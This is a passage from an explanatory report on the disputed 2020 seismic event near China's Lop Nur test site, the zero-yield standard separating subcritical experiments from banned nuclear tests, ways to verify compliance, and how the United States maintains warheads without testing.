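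If the two signals come from separate events, the second is the explosion in the American trace and the first is unexplained. SWP's account needs the reverse order. Two events would also complicate the comparison of P and S waves, because waves from the first would still have been arriving when the second began. The signals might instead be waves from one event that took different paths through the crust. The CTBTO's count of two events makes this less likely, but it is hard to exclude with one station.

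SWP also argues from the yield that the explosion was probably nuclear. It assumes that the explosion was decoupled, which raises Yeaw's figure of 10 tonnes to several hundred, more than permitted experiments with chemical explosives use. This argument is circular, because the evidence for decoupling is the claim that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without decoupling, the signal could have come from only about 5 tonnes of chemical explosive, or from no explosive at all. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

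### Thirty events in three days

Small seismic events are common in this part of China, and the routine bulletin leaves most of them out. Ivan Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) examines the same days. The CTBTO's analysts have listed more than 5,000 events in and around the region since 2003, but Kitov estimates that their list is complete only above about magnitude 4.0.

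Kitov compared the IMS records for 21 to 23 June with templates from 76 well-recorded past events. The search covered three days because news reports had not made clear which time zone the date referred to. Software then grouped matches at different stations into events. It gave more weight to stations that had often recorded earlier events from the same place and rejected groups that lacked enough support from such stations.

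The search produced 30 events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. The routine bulletin contained one, a magnitude 3.9 event at 10:38 on 22 June, 80 minutes after the disputed signal. Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for a possible secret test. Twenty of the 30 events fell within the same nine hours of the day, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly. Kitov takes this as a sign that most came from open-pit mining and other industry.

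Kitov does not identify the 09:18 event among the 30, and no analyst has reviewed the list, so the study does not directly support or refute the American claim. Its templates were also poorly suited to finding a nuclear test, because they came from bulletin events recorded since 2003 and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

The number of events matters for judging coincidence. The search found about ten a day in Kitov's area of nearly 600,000 square kilometres. If they were spread evenly, one would occur within 100 km of the test site roughly every two days. The true rate there is probably lower, because the events cluster in known mining and earthquake areas. Even so, a small event near Lop Nur is not unusual in itself.

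The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on how the Americans found this signal. If they already had reason to think that China would test on 22 June and then found a signal at the expected time, it would be strong evidence. If they searched years of records for signals that resembled explosions, they were likely to find a few by chance. DiNanno did not say in his speech whether the suspicion or the signal came first.

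### What satellites showed

Two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez, also looked for marks on the surface in commercial satellite images. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, they compared images of the northern tunnel area, where China reportedly carried out some of its smaller underground tests, from 26 March 2020 and 25 June, three days after the alleged explosion. They found no significant change but called the result inconclusive. The test site is large, and a small explosion deep underground might leave no visible trace.

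They also searched geological databases and found no seismic event at the site that day. The nearest was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away, whose time matches the single event in the CTBTO's bulletin. Their article cites only Floyd's first statement. The CTBTO has since confirmed two events, so the missing signal is weak evidence that nothing happened at the site. Public earthquake lists do not include events as small as magnitude 2.75 in this region.

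Images from later years show that China has dug new tunnels, drilled shafts, and built roads, power lines and staff housing at Lop Nur. Renny Babiarz, who analyses satellite images for the company AllSource Analysis, told Science that two recent shafts were "most likely" meant for tests that produce a nuclear yield. This evidence is more relevant to DiNanno's second claim, about preparations, than to what happened in June 2020. SWP points out that Russia and the United States have also been building at their test sites.

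### What secret intelligence could add

Some former officials believe that the seismic signal is only a small part of the American case. Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's present responsibilities at the State Department during Trump's first term, calls the allegation highly credible in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026). He argues that officials could only have known what yields China was planning from intelligence, and notes that the 2020 compliance report had a classified annex with more information on China. Ford helped prepare that report and favours small American tests in response, so he is well informed but has a stake in the argument.

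Only hints of what such intelligence might contain are public. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether the government had anything beyond the seismic data. A former senior official told CNN that information about the 2020 test had been declassified. According to United24 Media, the Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests. A series would be harder to dismiss as an accident or a misread earthquake, but officials have publicly named only one date.

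Radioactive debris or xenon collected by American aircraft in the weeks after 22 June would come closest to proving a nuclear test, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced such a detection. Intercepted conversations between weapons scientists could reveal what they meant to do, and perhaps what they measured afterwards. Satellite images could show equipment and preparations, but not whether a chain reaction became self-sustaining.

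That last distinction matters because evidence of a secretive experiment at 09:18 would fit both a permitted subcritical experiment and a forbidden test. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that a safety experiment may have produced more energy than its designers expected, as happened several times in the American programme.

Washington might also have a better way of interpreting the signal. Rodgers and Bermudez point to chemical explosions that the United States set off between 2021 and 2023 to study how small, concealed nuclear tests might look to sensors. They suggest the results may have helped officials reinterpret the 2020 data, which would explain why DiNanno was so much more definite than earlier compliance reports. This is speculation, but others could check it if the government published its method along with its conclusion.

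Undisclosed evidence can justify a government's confidence in its own claim, but other governments have to take that evidence on trust. By mid-February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a note from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

The small earthquake under the Kara Sea in August 1997 was at first suspected to be a Russian nuclear test. It moved the ground more than five times as much as the Lop Nur event did, and seismologists could combine records from several stations. They placed it well away from the test site, which removed the main support for the case that it was a nuclear test.

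The Kara Sea case is a reason not to treat a signal near a test site as evidence of a test. It does not add evidence that the Lop Nur event was an earthquake, because the kind of evidence that resolved the Kara Sea case is missing here. Nobody has found a second good recording of the 2020 event, and its location is still uncertain.

Suspicions can arise even where monitoring is good. In September 2017, after North Korea's last test earlier that month, China's earthquake agency reported a magnitude 3.4 event in North Korea as a "suspected explosion". South Korean officials thought it was natural, and the CTBTO judged it "unlikely man-made", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*. In that case, seismologists had many recordings and six known explosions nearby for comparison.

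### What would settle it

The best new evidence would probably come from China. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers whose data are mostly closed to outsiders, and that Chinese seismologists "surely" have recordings of the event. Data from several stations close to the source could locate it to within a few kilometres and might show its depth. The stations would also record P and S waves on different sides of the source.

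A source many kilometres deep would rule out a test, as it did for the larger earthquake that Gibbons and colleagues studied in 2022. A shallow source in the tunnel area with weak S waves in every direction would make an explosion very likely. If the same stations had also recorded China's tests in the 1990s, seismologists could compare the waveforms directly. The records would still not distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, and other governments would want a way to check that China had not altered the data.

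Any radioactive xenon that escaped in 2020 decayed long ago, so it can serve as evidence only if somebody collected it at the time. Samples and measurements from that summer might still be worth re-examining, using the event's precise time and rough location. Finding no xenon would prove little, because the rock may have held the gas in.

An inspection could still find evidence of a nuclear test, because longer-lived fission products such as caesium-137 would remain in the rock for decades. Instruments at the surface can also detect cavities and damaged rock through small changes in gravity and electrical resistance, and the CTBTO planned to try such methods in an exercise in Namibia in 2026. But China's 22 earlier underground tests also left radioactive material behind, so inspectors would have to find the right place and show that what they found there was recent.

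None of this is available until the treaty enters into force. If it were in force, Osugi writes, the United States could first ask China for an explanation and then request an inspection. Osugi also suggests that voluntary notice of large chemical blasts might prevent such suspicions, but the treaty's threshold for that notice is 300 tonnes, far above a 5-tonne chemical explosion.

Uncertainty about the location would also hinder an inspection. Inspectors may search 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 36 km across. The CTBTO's two points are 60 km apart, and both are more than 100 km from the tunnels the Americans suspect. Inspectors would need better seismic records, most likely China's, to decide where to look.

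## Where is the line between a permitted experiment and a forbidden test?

Even if inspectors found the right tunnel at Lop Nur, traces of split plutonium from 2020 would not prove that China had broken the test ban. Under the zero-yield reading, experiments may split some plutonium atoms as long as they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 such experiments by May 2024, and it accuses Russia of others that exceeded this limit. Instruments outside the host country cannot distinguish permitted experiments from forbidden ones. Researchers have worked out ways to check on site, but no state is known to have let another try them.

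### How the powers settled on zero

The treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them. During the negotiations, the United States proposed a yield limit of 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent and Britain proposed 45 kilograms, according to de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*. These limits would have allowed some hydronuclear tests, which are very small explosions with a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States and the Soviet Union had both used such tests to study the safety of their weapons and the performance of new designs. The Soviet Union defined hydronuclear tests as those with yields of up to 100 kilograms.

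Other states and campaign groups wanted to ban every explosive experiment that involved any fission. American negotiators replied that a literal zero was impossible, because even an untouched lump of fissile material releases a little fission energy. In August 1995 President Clinton proposed a "zero yield" treaty, and the Arms Control Association reads the negotiating record as showing that Article I adopted this proposal. The phrase is slightly misleading, because the Americans took it to rule out only self-sustaining chain reactions, and a permitted experiment may release some nuclear energy. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, describes subcritical experiments as producing no nuclear yield, a common shorthand that is not strictly true.

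Sources differ somewhat on how firmly other states accepted this reading. Rusten says that the negotiators agreed on it, relying on fact sheets from the US State Department. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues say more cautiously that the other nuclear-armed states have "largely followed" the American interpretation, but that no document formally codifies it.

The moratoria are even vaguer than the treaty. Britain, France and the United States have said that theirs rule out any supercritical test. Russia and China may interpret their own promises more narrowly, and no joint text rules that out. The State Department has argued that such differences matter even at tiny yields, because a state that allows itself more than its rivals do could gain an advantage over the years. The evidence that states share an interpretation is fairly good for the treaty but weaker for the moratoria, which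 governments rely on while the treaty is not in force.

### Why the limit is a chain reaction and not a weight of TNT

The number of neutrons in a piece of plutonium, N, changes at a rate that depends on how many there already are:

dN/dt = αN

The number of neutrons in the plutonium changes exponentially at a rate α, growing when α is positive and shrinking when it is negative. When chemical explosives compress the plutonium, α rises, and it falls again as the material flies apart. In a subcritical experiment α stays below zero throughout, but in a supercritical test it briefly rises above zero.

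This bases the treaty's limit on what an explosion is, since a state that never lets a growing chain reaction start has not caused a nuclear explosion of any size. A yield limit in kilograms would have allowed small nuclear explosions, and governments would have argued about how small they had to be.

The drawback of this line is that an experiment in which α just passes zero releases hardly more energy than one in which α stays just below it, because the energy rises smoothly with α, though steeply. Researchers also disagree about how much energy a permitted experiment can release. Jones and von Hippel (1997), in *Transparency measures for subcritical experiments under the CTBT*, calculated that a pure fission experiment that stays subcritical throughout should yield no more than 0.1 microgram of TNT equivalent. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues treat 0.1 milligram as typical and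 estimate that a subcritical experiment could in principle release up to a few tens of grams. The two upper limits differ by a factor of several hundred million, presumably because they rest on different assumptions about what an experimenter might do.

If the later estimate is right, a yield of one gram could come from either a permitted experiment or a forbidden test. The yield alone proves that a chain reaction became self-sustaining only when it exceeds a few tens of grams.

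| Yield (TNT equivalent) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 microgram | Upper limit for a strictly subcritical fission experiment, according to Jones and von Hippel |
| 0.1 milligram | Typical subcritical experiment, according to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues |
| A few tens of grams | Upper limit for any subcritical experiment, according to the same researchers |
| 1.8 kilograms | Threshold that the United States once proposed |
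| 45 kilograms | Threshold that Britain once proposed |
| 100 kilograms | Upper limit of a hydronuclear test by the Soviet definition |
| About 1 tonne | Yield below which distant sensors would probably miss a test |
| About 500 tonnes | Smallest explosion that the CTBTO says it can identify worldwide |

### What distant sensors miss

A one-kilogram nuclear explosion is half a million times smaller than the 500 tonnes at which the CTBTO is confident of identifying a test. Better seismometers would not solve the problem, because chemical explosives drive these experiments and cause most of the ground shaking when their yield exceeds the nuclear yield. Even a nearby seismometer could at best show that something had exploded.

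Radioactive gas would be a better clue, but the experimenters seal the debris in a vessel. Even a subcritical experiment creates some fission products, so a faint leak would not show which kind of experiment had caused it. De Troullioud De Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and Kütt concluded in a 2025 conference paper, *Verification technologies for the zero-yield standard*, that the IMS cannot detect very low-yield experiments, let alone distinguish supercritical ones from subcritical ones.

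Satellite images are not decisive either. In 2023, CNN published images of new tunnels under mountains, new roads and new storage facilities at the American, Russian and Chinese test sites, so each government could point to similar work by the other two. Even purely chemical explosions cause suspicion. The United States set some off in a Nevada tunnel in October 2023 and May 2024 to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, and Russia was among those that questioned what the Americans were doing there, according to Rusten.

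### Thirty-four experiments under Nevada

The NNSA carries out the American subcritical experiments in PULSE (called U1a until 2024), a laboratory about 300 metres beneath the Nevada desert. Scientists from the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratories design the experiments. Workers drilled the first shafts in 1968 for a nuclear test that never took place, and the site hosted another test, Ledoux, in 1990. After the moratorium of 1992, the Los Alamos engineer Ron Cosimi suggested using the site for a new kind of experiment, according to *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article in the laboratory's own magazine.

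In each experiment, instruments record how the plutonium moves and reacts as the explosives compress it. The NNSA (2024) says the results support the safety, reliability and effectiveness of American warheads, mainly by improving the computer models that have replaced nuclear tests. A Los Alamos programme director told Gibson that the experiments also help to evaluate new design concepts. In *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025), the Los Alamos weapons designer Candace Joggerst looked forward to an experiment, planned for early 2026, that would try out one of her own designs for the first time.

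The United States carried out its 27th experiment on 5 December 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and its 34th on 14 May 2024, or about one every 20 months. The NNSS, which runs the Nevada site, reports that the country is preparing to carry out about three a year by the end of the decade, roughly five times that rate.

It is less clear what has happened since May 2024. Test site officials had scheduled another experiment for April 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Trump* (2025), a trade newsletter report. The NNSA's acting head at the time did not comment when the newsletter's reporters asked whether it had gone ahead. Los Alamos then planned a series of five to start in early 2026. The NNSA appears not to have announced a 35th experiment. There may have been none, or the agency may have stopped announcing them promptly. If it has, the timing is bad, because Washington's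 main complaint about Russia and China is that they are secretive about the same kind of work.

Two new machines should make the experiments more informative. ZEUS, which Los Alamos expects to be fully operational in the next few years, will probe the plutonium with neutrons to measure how close it comes to a self-sustaining reaction. Scorpius, an accelerator about 120 metres long, will take a series of images late in the compression. Its builders expect it to be running in the early 2030s. The laboratory now has one X-ray machine, Cygnus, which dates from 2003.

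ZEUS will measure the quantity that separates a permitted experiment from a forbidden test. If the NNSA chose to share some of that data, it could show other governments that an experiment had stayed below the line. The data would also reveal a good deal about the weapon, so other researchers have looked for measurements that reveal less.

The NNSA states that all 34 experiments met the zero-yield standard. Officials have shown the laboratory to outside experts, including a group that visited in November 2023, but no other government has measured an experiment there. The technical case for staying below the line is strong. Marvin Adams, then the NNSA's head of defence programmes, told reporters in December 2024 that the experiments are all designed to stay subcritical and that they could give the agency the information it needed. *For science, keep it subcritical, NNSA defense programs head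 says* (Salem, 2024) quotes him as adding that he could not say what the next administration would decide. In May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright likewise saw no need for explosive testing but acknowledged that the president could still choose it, according to Exchange Monitor's *Wright* (2026).

### What is public about Russia and China

Much less is public about the Russian and Chinese programmes. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues name the United States, Russia and China as the only states that allegedly carry out subcritical experiments. Rusten notes that all three, unlike France, still do weapons-related work at their former test sites. Neither Russia nor China publishes the kind of running count, with dates and stated purposes, that the United States has published, so outsiders cannot compare a suspicious event with a list of declared ones.

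Russia also has more experience with explosions just above the line, from the Soviet hydronuclear tests. The public evidence about China is mainly satellite images and American allegations. The State Department's 2019 phrase about China, "weapon-related tests or experiments", covers both legal and illegal work. If the energy of the June 2020 event was nuclear, the event was far too large to be a subcritical experiment.

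### The charges against Russia

The American charge first became public on 29 May 2019, when Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to its moratorium in the way the zero-yield standard requires. A Wall Street Journal reporter asked whether Russia was carrying out such tests or had only set up its site on Novaya Zemlya so that it could. According to the Arms Control Association, which disputes the allegation, Ashley would say only that Russia had the "capability". Having that capability does not violate the standard, and the United States has it too.

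The State Department went further in its compliance report that August, concluding that some Russian activities had failed to meet the zero-yield standard and that Russia had not kept to its moratorium. In the next year's report, as quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a hawkish American research institute, the Department assessed that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield". But it admitted that it did not know how many, "if any", of the Russian experiments in 2019 had been supercritical or self-sustaining.

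These statements are compatible, since the admission covers only one year, but they show how easy it is to confuse one standard with another. A subcritical experiment creates a tiny nuclear yield, so evidence of some yield would establish a violation only if the yield was above a few tens of grams, or if American intelligence had learned about the reaction itself, for example from Russian documents or conversations. The Department has not published the yield or date of any Russian experiment. It has suggested that some nuclear energy may have escaped from the container in which Russia sets off the explosives. This could explain how foreign sensors detected anything, but the public text does not include what they recorded.

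The State Department repeated its conclusions in later reports, up to 2025. Russia denies the charge. In November 2025 President Putin told his security council that Russia had always strictly kept to its obligations under the treaty, but how reassuring that is depends on how strictly Russia interprets the treaty. Seismologists cannot settle the matter either, because if the alleged tests were hydronuclear, as they are usually described, they were far too small to be detected by the arrays that monitor Novaya Zemlya.

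According to an earlier official American statement, also quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy, Russia's testing would help it improve its weapons, while the United States had given up such benefits by keeping to zero yield. Russia's experience makes the first claim plausible, but the second fits poorly with Adams's testimony that his agency could learn what it needed without crossing the line.

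The charge matters more now because it has become a reason for American testing. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) linked President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" to the State Department's findings on Russia and China. DiNanno confirmed the link in the Geneva speech, saying the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria on "yield-producing" tests (quoted in Schneider 2026, *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*).

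If so, an equal basis would mean American experiments that cross the line slightly, which is hard to reconcile with Wright's assurance that the planned tests would be "noncritical". *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that an internal NNSA planning document of February 2026 set the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out the president's directive. American law already requires the agency to be able to carry out a simple underground test within 36 months, a period that, counted from the president's order, ends in October 2028. The deadline would suit a return to explosive testing, but the wording that Kimball quotes does not specify the kind of test.

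### Measuring the radiation as it happens

An inspector near the experiment could learn much more than one relying on distant sensors. Each fission releases neutrons and gamma rays, so the total radiation released during an experiment measures how many atoms split. Jones and von Hippel calculated in 1997 that detectors at the site should be able to rule out any yield above a few grams of TNT equivalent, even under conditions that weakened the signal.

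That would exclude everything the Americans and the British once proposed to allow, and most of the purposes a hydronuclear test might serve. It would not prove strict compliance. By the same calculations, a pure fission experiment that obeyed the rule would yield at most 0.1 microgram, one ten-millionth of a gram, and an experiment that broke the rule by releasing a milligram would still pass the check. Jones and von Hippel also noted that in some experiments hydrogen isotopes fuse and release energy and neutrons of their own, so a high reading need not mean that the fission reaction became self-sustaining. Inspectors would then have to examine the fission products as well.

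The NNSA has considered a different measurement, which would detect a chain reaction directly. In November 2023 Adams suggested to *Arms Control Today* that inspectors should measure how quickly the radiation fades. In a subcritical experiment, neutron and gamma-ray production drops off very rapidly because no chain reaction sustains it. *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024) reports that Adams thought this the most reliable way to confirm that no self-sustained reaction had occurred. Rusten likewise expects that any agreed method would rely on standardised neutron detectors, and notes that the American laboratories have studied methods for possible use at PULSE.

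This approach has an advantage over measuring the yield, because the rate at which the neutrons fade depends on α, the quantity the treaty's limit is about. But the detectors have to be in place and working during the experiment, so the host must invite the inspectors beforehand, and the method cannot resolve an accusation about a past experiment. The NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, offered in June 2023 to develop a system of mutual observation, but by June 2024 American, Russian and Chinese officials had held no technical talks on it.

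### Reading the debris afterwards

Debris preserves evidence for longer. Each radioactive fission product emits gamma rays at particular energies, so it appears as a set of peaks in a gamma spectrum, which is a count of the rays at each energy. More fission produces stronger peaks. Von Hippel worked on this idea in 2021 with Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Christopher Fichtlscherer, who have both developed it since.

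Inspectors would not know how the debris had settled, so the researchers divide the strength of each fission-product peak by that of a plutonium-239 peak, assuming that both materials are spread in the same way. If nothing else changes, this ratio rises in a straight line with the yield, starting above zero because stored plutonium slowly produces fission products before any experiment. Several other features of the experiment also change the ratio. These features usually vary, and the host may want to keep them secret.

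The 2026 study used machine learning to get round this. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated 66 million spectra for experiments with yields from a tenth of a milligram to a tonne, as a detector would record them between a month and a year afterwards. They varied the conditions that inspectors would not know and added realistic random noise. They then trained models on 82 peak ratios from each spectrum to determine whether the yield was above a chosen threshold and to estimate the yield itself. The best of the six kinds of model they compared builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A simple neural network did slightly worse.

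With the threshold set at one kilogram, the model was right more than 95 per cent of the time, even when the true yield was within 100 grams of the threshold. Its mistakes were concentrated near the threshold. With a threshold of 10 kilograms, it classified 2 per cent of 13-kilogram tests as below the threshold and 13 per cent of 9-kilogram tests as above it. Its yield estimates were off by 12.4 per cent on average, and four-fifths of them were between 16.5 per cent too low and 19.7 per cent too high. The model worked best for yields between about 100 grams and one kilogram.

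Errors of this size would be acceptable in a dispute between nuclear powers. If an inspector measured a nuclear yield of about 500 grams of TNT, give or take 100, from a Russian experiment, that would prove a violation, because no subcritical experiment could release so much.

The main reservation is that all of these results come from simulations. The researchers tested the models on spectra held out from training, but the same programs had produced both sets. Real debris may differ from the simulated debris in ways that nobody has thought to include. The study gives some reason to worry about this, because models trained on a narrow range of conditions did badly on a wider one. The researchers suggest that adding even a small amount of real data to the training would help, but no state is likely to hand over spectra from its own experiments. Giving the models more information about the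 experiment improves their accuracy only if the information is correct, and inspectors would usually get it from the host.

A second limitation is physical: the debris shows how many atoms split, but not directly whether α was ever positive. In related work, the same group found that they could infer this only when they already knew the plausible range of the other factors. Between the tiny yields of ordinary subcritical experiments and the few tens of grams at which the answer becomes certain, the method can narrow the possibilities but not settle the question, so a state could still cross the line by a small margin without being caught.

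### Should the line be a number after all?

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues therefore suggest that governments reconsider a yield threshold. They argue that a standard should serve the treaty's purpose and allow inspectors to reach a conclusion, and that the present one arguably does neither. A threshold would suit their method well. Reporting only whether the yield was above or below the threshold would also reveal less than an estimate of the yield, which the host might regard as secret. They are fairly confident that, under a limit of around one gram, a state with little knowledge of weapons science would find these experiments useless for developing new warheads. They are unsure how far that limit would restrain the established powers, and think that a limit in milligrams might restrain them better but be harder to verify.

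If, as the proposal's own figures suggest, a subcritical experiment can yield up to a few tens of grams, a one-gram limit would forbid some experiments that are legal today and permit some supercritical ones that are now banned. The United States would have to accept a new restriction on its work at PULSE, and every state would have to accept some very small self-sustaining chain reactions. Governments rejected numerical limits in the 1990s partly because a ban on all explosions was simpler to defend, and a new limit would revive the argument over whether it should be a little higher.

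How much this matters depends on what one is worried about. Someone worried that Russia is gaining from tests of several kilograms should welcome a one-gram threshold, because inspectors could enforce it. Someone who values the ban because it has no exceptions will prefer the present rule, even though inspectors could not catch the smallest violations. Adams's method would keep the present rule and check compliance with it directly, but only for experiments that a state had agreed in advance to let others watch.

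## How do states maintain and change warheads without testing?

Subcritical experiments supply only part of what a nuclear power needs to know about its warheads. Since its last nuclear test, in September 1992, the United States has relied on inspections, old test records, laboratory experiments and computer models to judge whether its warheads would still work. This programme, called stockpile stewardship, has worked well for warheads that stay close to tested designs. There is much less evidence on how far engineers can safely move from those designs. This matters now because the United States is developing its first new warhead in nearly four decades and its laboratories have begun to use artificial intelligence.

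### A yearly judgement

The NNSA runs the programme. It is a semi-autonomous agency of the Energy Department, created in 2000 (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2025). The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories design the nuclear parts, and Sandia engineers most of the rest.

Technicians take some warheads apart every year to look for ageing and faults. The military also flies warheads that carry instruments in place of the nuclear package, and these instruments send back measurements (NNSA, 2022). The flights can check almost everything except the nuclear explosion.

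The laboratories depend on computer models to predict how a warhead would explode, and they check the models against the test archive and new experiments. These include subcritical experiments in Nevada and work with X-ray machines and the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that fuses hydrogen. In one recent experiment, Livermore researchers exposed weapons-grade plutonium to a pulse of neutrons from fusion for the first time, to learn how well warheads would survive an enemy's missile defences. *LLNL Experiment Marks Major Step Forward in Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, from the American defence association AFCEA, gives the fusion energy as 3.6 megajoules. That is equal to about 860 grams of TNT, far more than a typical subcritical experiment releases. The experiment was still legal, because the State Department's analysis of the treaty lists laser fusion among the permitted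 activities.

The results feed into an annual assessment, which President Clinton ordered in August 1995 when he proposed the zero-yield treaty. Since 1996 the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which would have to use the weapons, have written letters each year on whether the country needs a nuclear test. By 2022 the directors had answered no for 25 years, though always only "at this time". Clinton also said the United States would be prepared to leave the treaty if the president learned that a weapon type critical to deterrence could no longer be certified with high confidence.

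An obvious weakness of the assessment is that the directors are vouching for a programme that funds their own laboratories. The military commander's separate letter and outside reviews, such as those by the National Academies, partly offset this, but they all rely heavily on evidence from the same laboratories.

### What the programme has found

Doubts about whether stewardship could work helped defeat the treaty in the US Senate in 1999. In 2012 the National Research Council found that the country was better able to maintain its warheads without testing than the council's predecessors had expected in 2002. Marvin Adams, who sat on the council's 2012 committee before he joined the NNSA, said that "we understand these weapons today even better than we did while testing".

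Scientists could come to understand warheads better without testing them. Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos engineer who began work there during the testing era, told Gibson that testing had been "the world's biggest shortcut". Designers could test a device to see whether it worked without understanding every detail of why. After 1992 they had to work out those details.

Several of the hardest problems have been in manufacturing. The W76, a submarine warhead, contains a material known as Fogbank, which American factories made in the 1980s. Production later stopped, and when the W76 needed refurbishing, restoring and recertifying the process took a great deal of work, which the NNSA completed only in 2008. Records of past nuclear tests were little help with this. The United States also lost the ability to make pits, the plutonium cores of its warheads, after 1989, though Los Alamos has since made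 certified pits again.

Plutonium slowly changes with age, and nobody has samples old enough to show what happens after a century. In 2007 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, put the minimum lifetime of plutonium pits at 85 to 100 years. The oldest American pits in service date from the 1970s, so they should last at least until about 2060. The 2012 committee knew of no critical ageing problem but wanted more research, for example on corrosion.

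The committee also warned that the inspections of recent years had not produced the amount or kind of data that future assessments of ageing would need. Funding for inspections had fallen from 195 million dollars in 2007 to 158 million in 2009, before the government promised to raise it again. A model cannot make up for the missing data, because it can only calculate the effect of a crack or a chemical change once somebody has found it.

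### What it means to validate a model

Modellers validate a model by comparing its predictions with measurements and deciding whether it is accurate enough for a particular use. They build the model from known physical laws and fill the gaps with measured quantities and adjustable numbers. They then calculate the result of a past experiment and compare it with what happened. A good match proves little if they have already adjusted the model to fit that experiment, so a fair check needs a result they have not used to adjust the model.

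This is a particular problem for a state that has stopped testing, because it gets no new full-scale results. If modellers use an old test to adjust a model, they can't also use it to check that model independently.

A model may also pass every available check and still fail in new conditions. Suppose someone calculates how fast a large raindrop falls but leaves out air resistance. Over a fall of one metre, air resistance has little effect, so the calculated speed is only about 6 per cent too high and rough measurements might not reveal the error. Over a fall of one kilometre, the calculation gives 140 metres per second, but the true speed is about 9.

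Confidence in a warhead model falls as a design moves away from those that were tested. Past tests may have revealed errors that affect similar designs, but something that hardly mattered in those tests might matter a great deal in a very different design. New experiments can test particular parts of the model under controlled conditions, but no legal experiment tests the whole detonation sequence in a complete warhead. Checking how the parts of the model work together therefore still depends on data from past nuclear tests.

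The weapons laboratories' computers became about a thousand times faster between the 2002 and 2012 reports, and El Capitan, now Livermore's most powerful machine, is more than a thousand times faster again. The added speed lets scientists calculate in finer detail and see how much the answer changes when they vary uncertain inputs, but it does not reveal effects that nobody has put into the model.

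### Putting a number on confidence

The laboratories express their confidence through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each important feature of a warhead, they estimate the margin M, which is the gap between the expected value and the lowest acceptable one. They then divide it by U, the combined uncertainty in both values:

confidence ratio = M / U

The same idea applies to any structure. Suppose a bridge must carry 40 tonnes and engineers expect it to hold 60, a margin of 20. If the uncertainty is 5 tonnes, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 4 and the bridge is very probably safe. If the engineers switch to an unfamiliar alloy, they may still expect it to hold 60 tonnes, but with an uncertainty of 25. The ratio falls to 0.8, and the bridge might fail.

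The National Research Council associates a ratio of margin to uncertainty well above one with high confidence, and a ratio close to or below one with lower confidence. It reported in 2012 that some American warheads had relatively high ratios and others relatively low ones, but did not name them. The laboratories can improve a ratio by widening the margin or reducing the uncertainty. A new design with a wider margin may still deserve less confidence if its uncertainty grows by a larger proportion.

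The method makes comparisons between options more systematic and shows where research would help most. Its weak point is the uncertainty estimate, U, because specialists can include only the sources of error they know about, so U would have been small for the raindrop calculation.

### Refurbish, reuse or replace

In 2002 the National Academies advised the laboratories to practise "change discipline", which meant remaking the nuclear parts as closely as possible to the originals. Ten years later the National Research Council thought that the science had improved enough to consider bigger changes. It distinguished three options:

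| Option | What happens to the nuclear parts | Link to past tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbishment | Engineers keep them or replace them with nearly identical ones | The same design |
| Reuse | Engineers take parts from a different warhead that has been in service | Each part comes from a fielded design, though the combination may be new |
| Replacement | Engineers make parts that start from a tested design but differ from it in some respects | A similar design |

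The Council considered all three feasible in principle but cautioned that some proposed safety and security improvements would need case-by-case analysis and, in some cases, more scientific understanding than existed at the time. In its 2010 nuclear policy review, the Obama administration strongly preferred refurbishment or reuse and allowed replacement only where nothing else could meet a critical goal.

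Refurbishment has the best record of maintaining warheads without testing. The life-extension programme for the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles, included changes to its nuclear package to make it more reliable, and the W76 has gone through a more extensive programme. The laboratories certified both warheads without a nuclear test.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The United States has tried before to replace ageing warheads with new ones. In 2004 Congress began funding the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would have had wider margins and been easier to make. The laboratories had to be able to certify it without a nuclear test.

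Los Alamos and Livermore competed for the design, and in 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's, mainly because officials were more confident that they could certify it without testing. It was closer to a design that the United States had already tested. Later that year Congress refused to fund the next stage, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009.

The project never reached certification, so nobody knows whether the laboratories could have fulfilled the promise. The National Research Council lists it among several initiatives that failed because of a mixture of technical and political objections, unclear policy and lack of money, but does not say which of these applied to it.

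### The W93

The W93, a warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles, has revived some of the same aims. It is supposed to be safer, more secure and easier to make and maintain than existing warheads, and to reduce the Navy's dependence on the W76. Officials have promised from the start that it will need no nuclear test, but have described its link to past tests in different ways.

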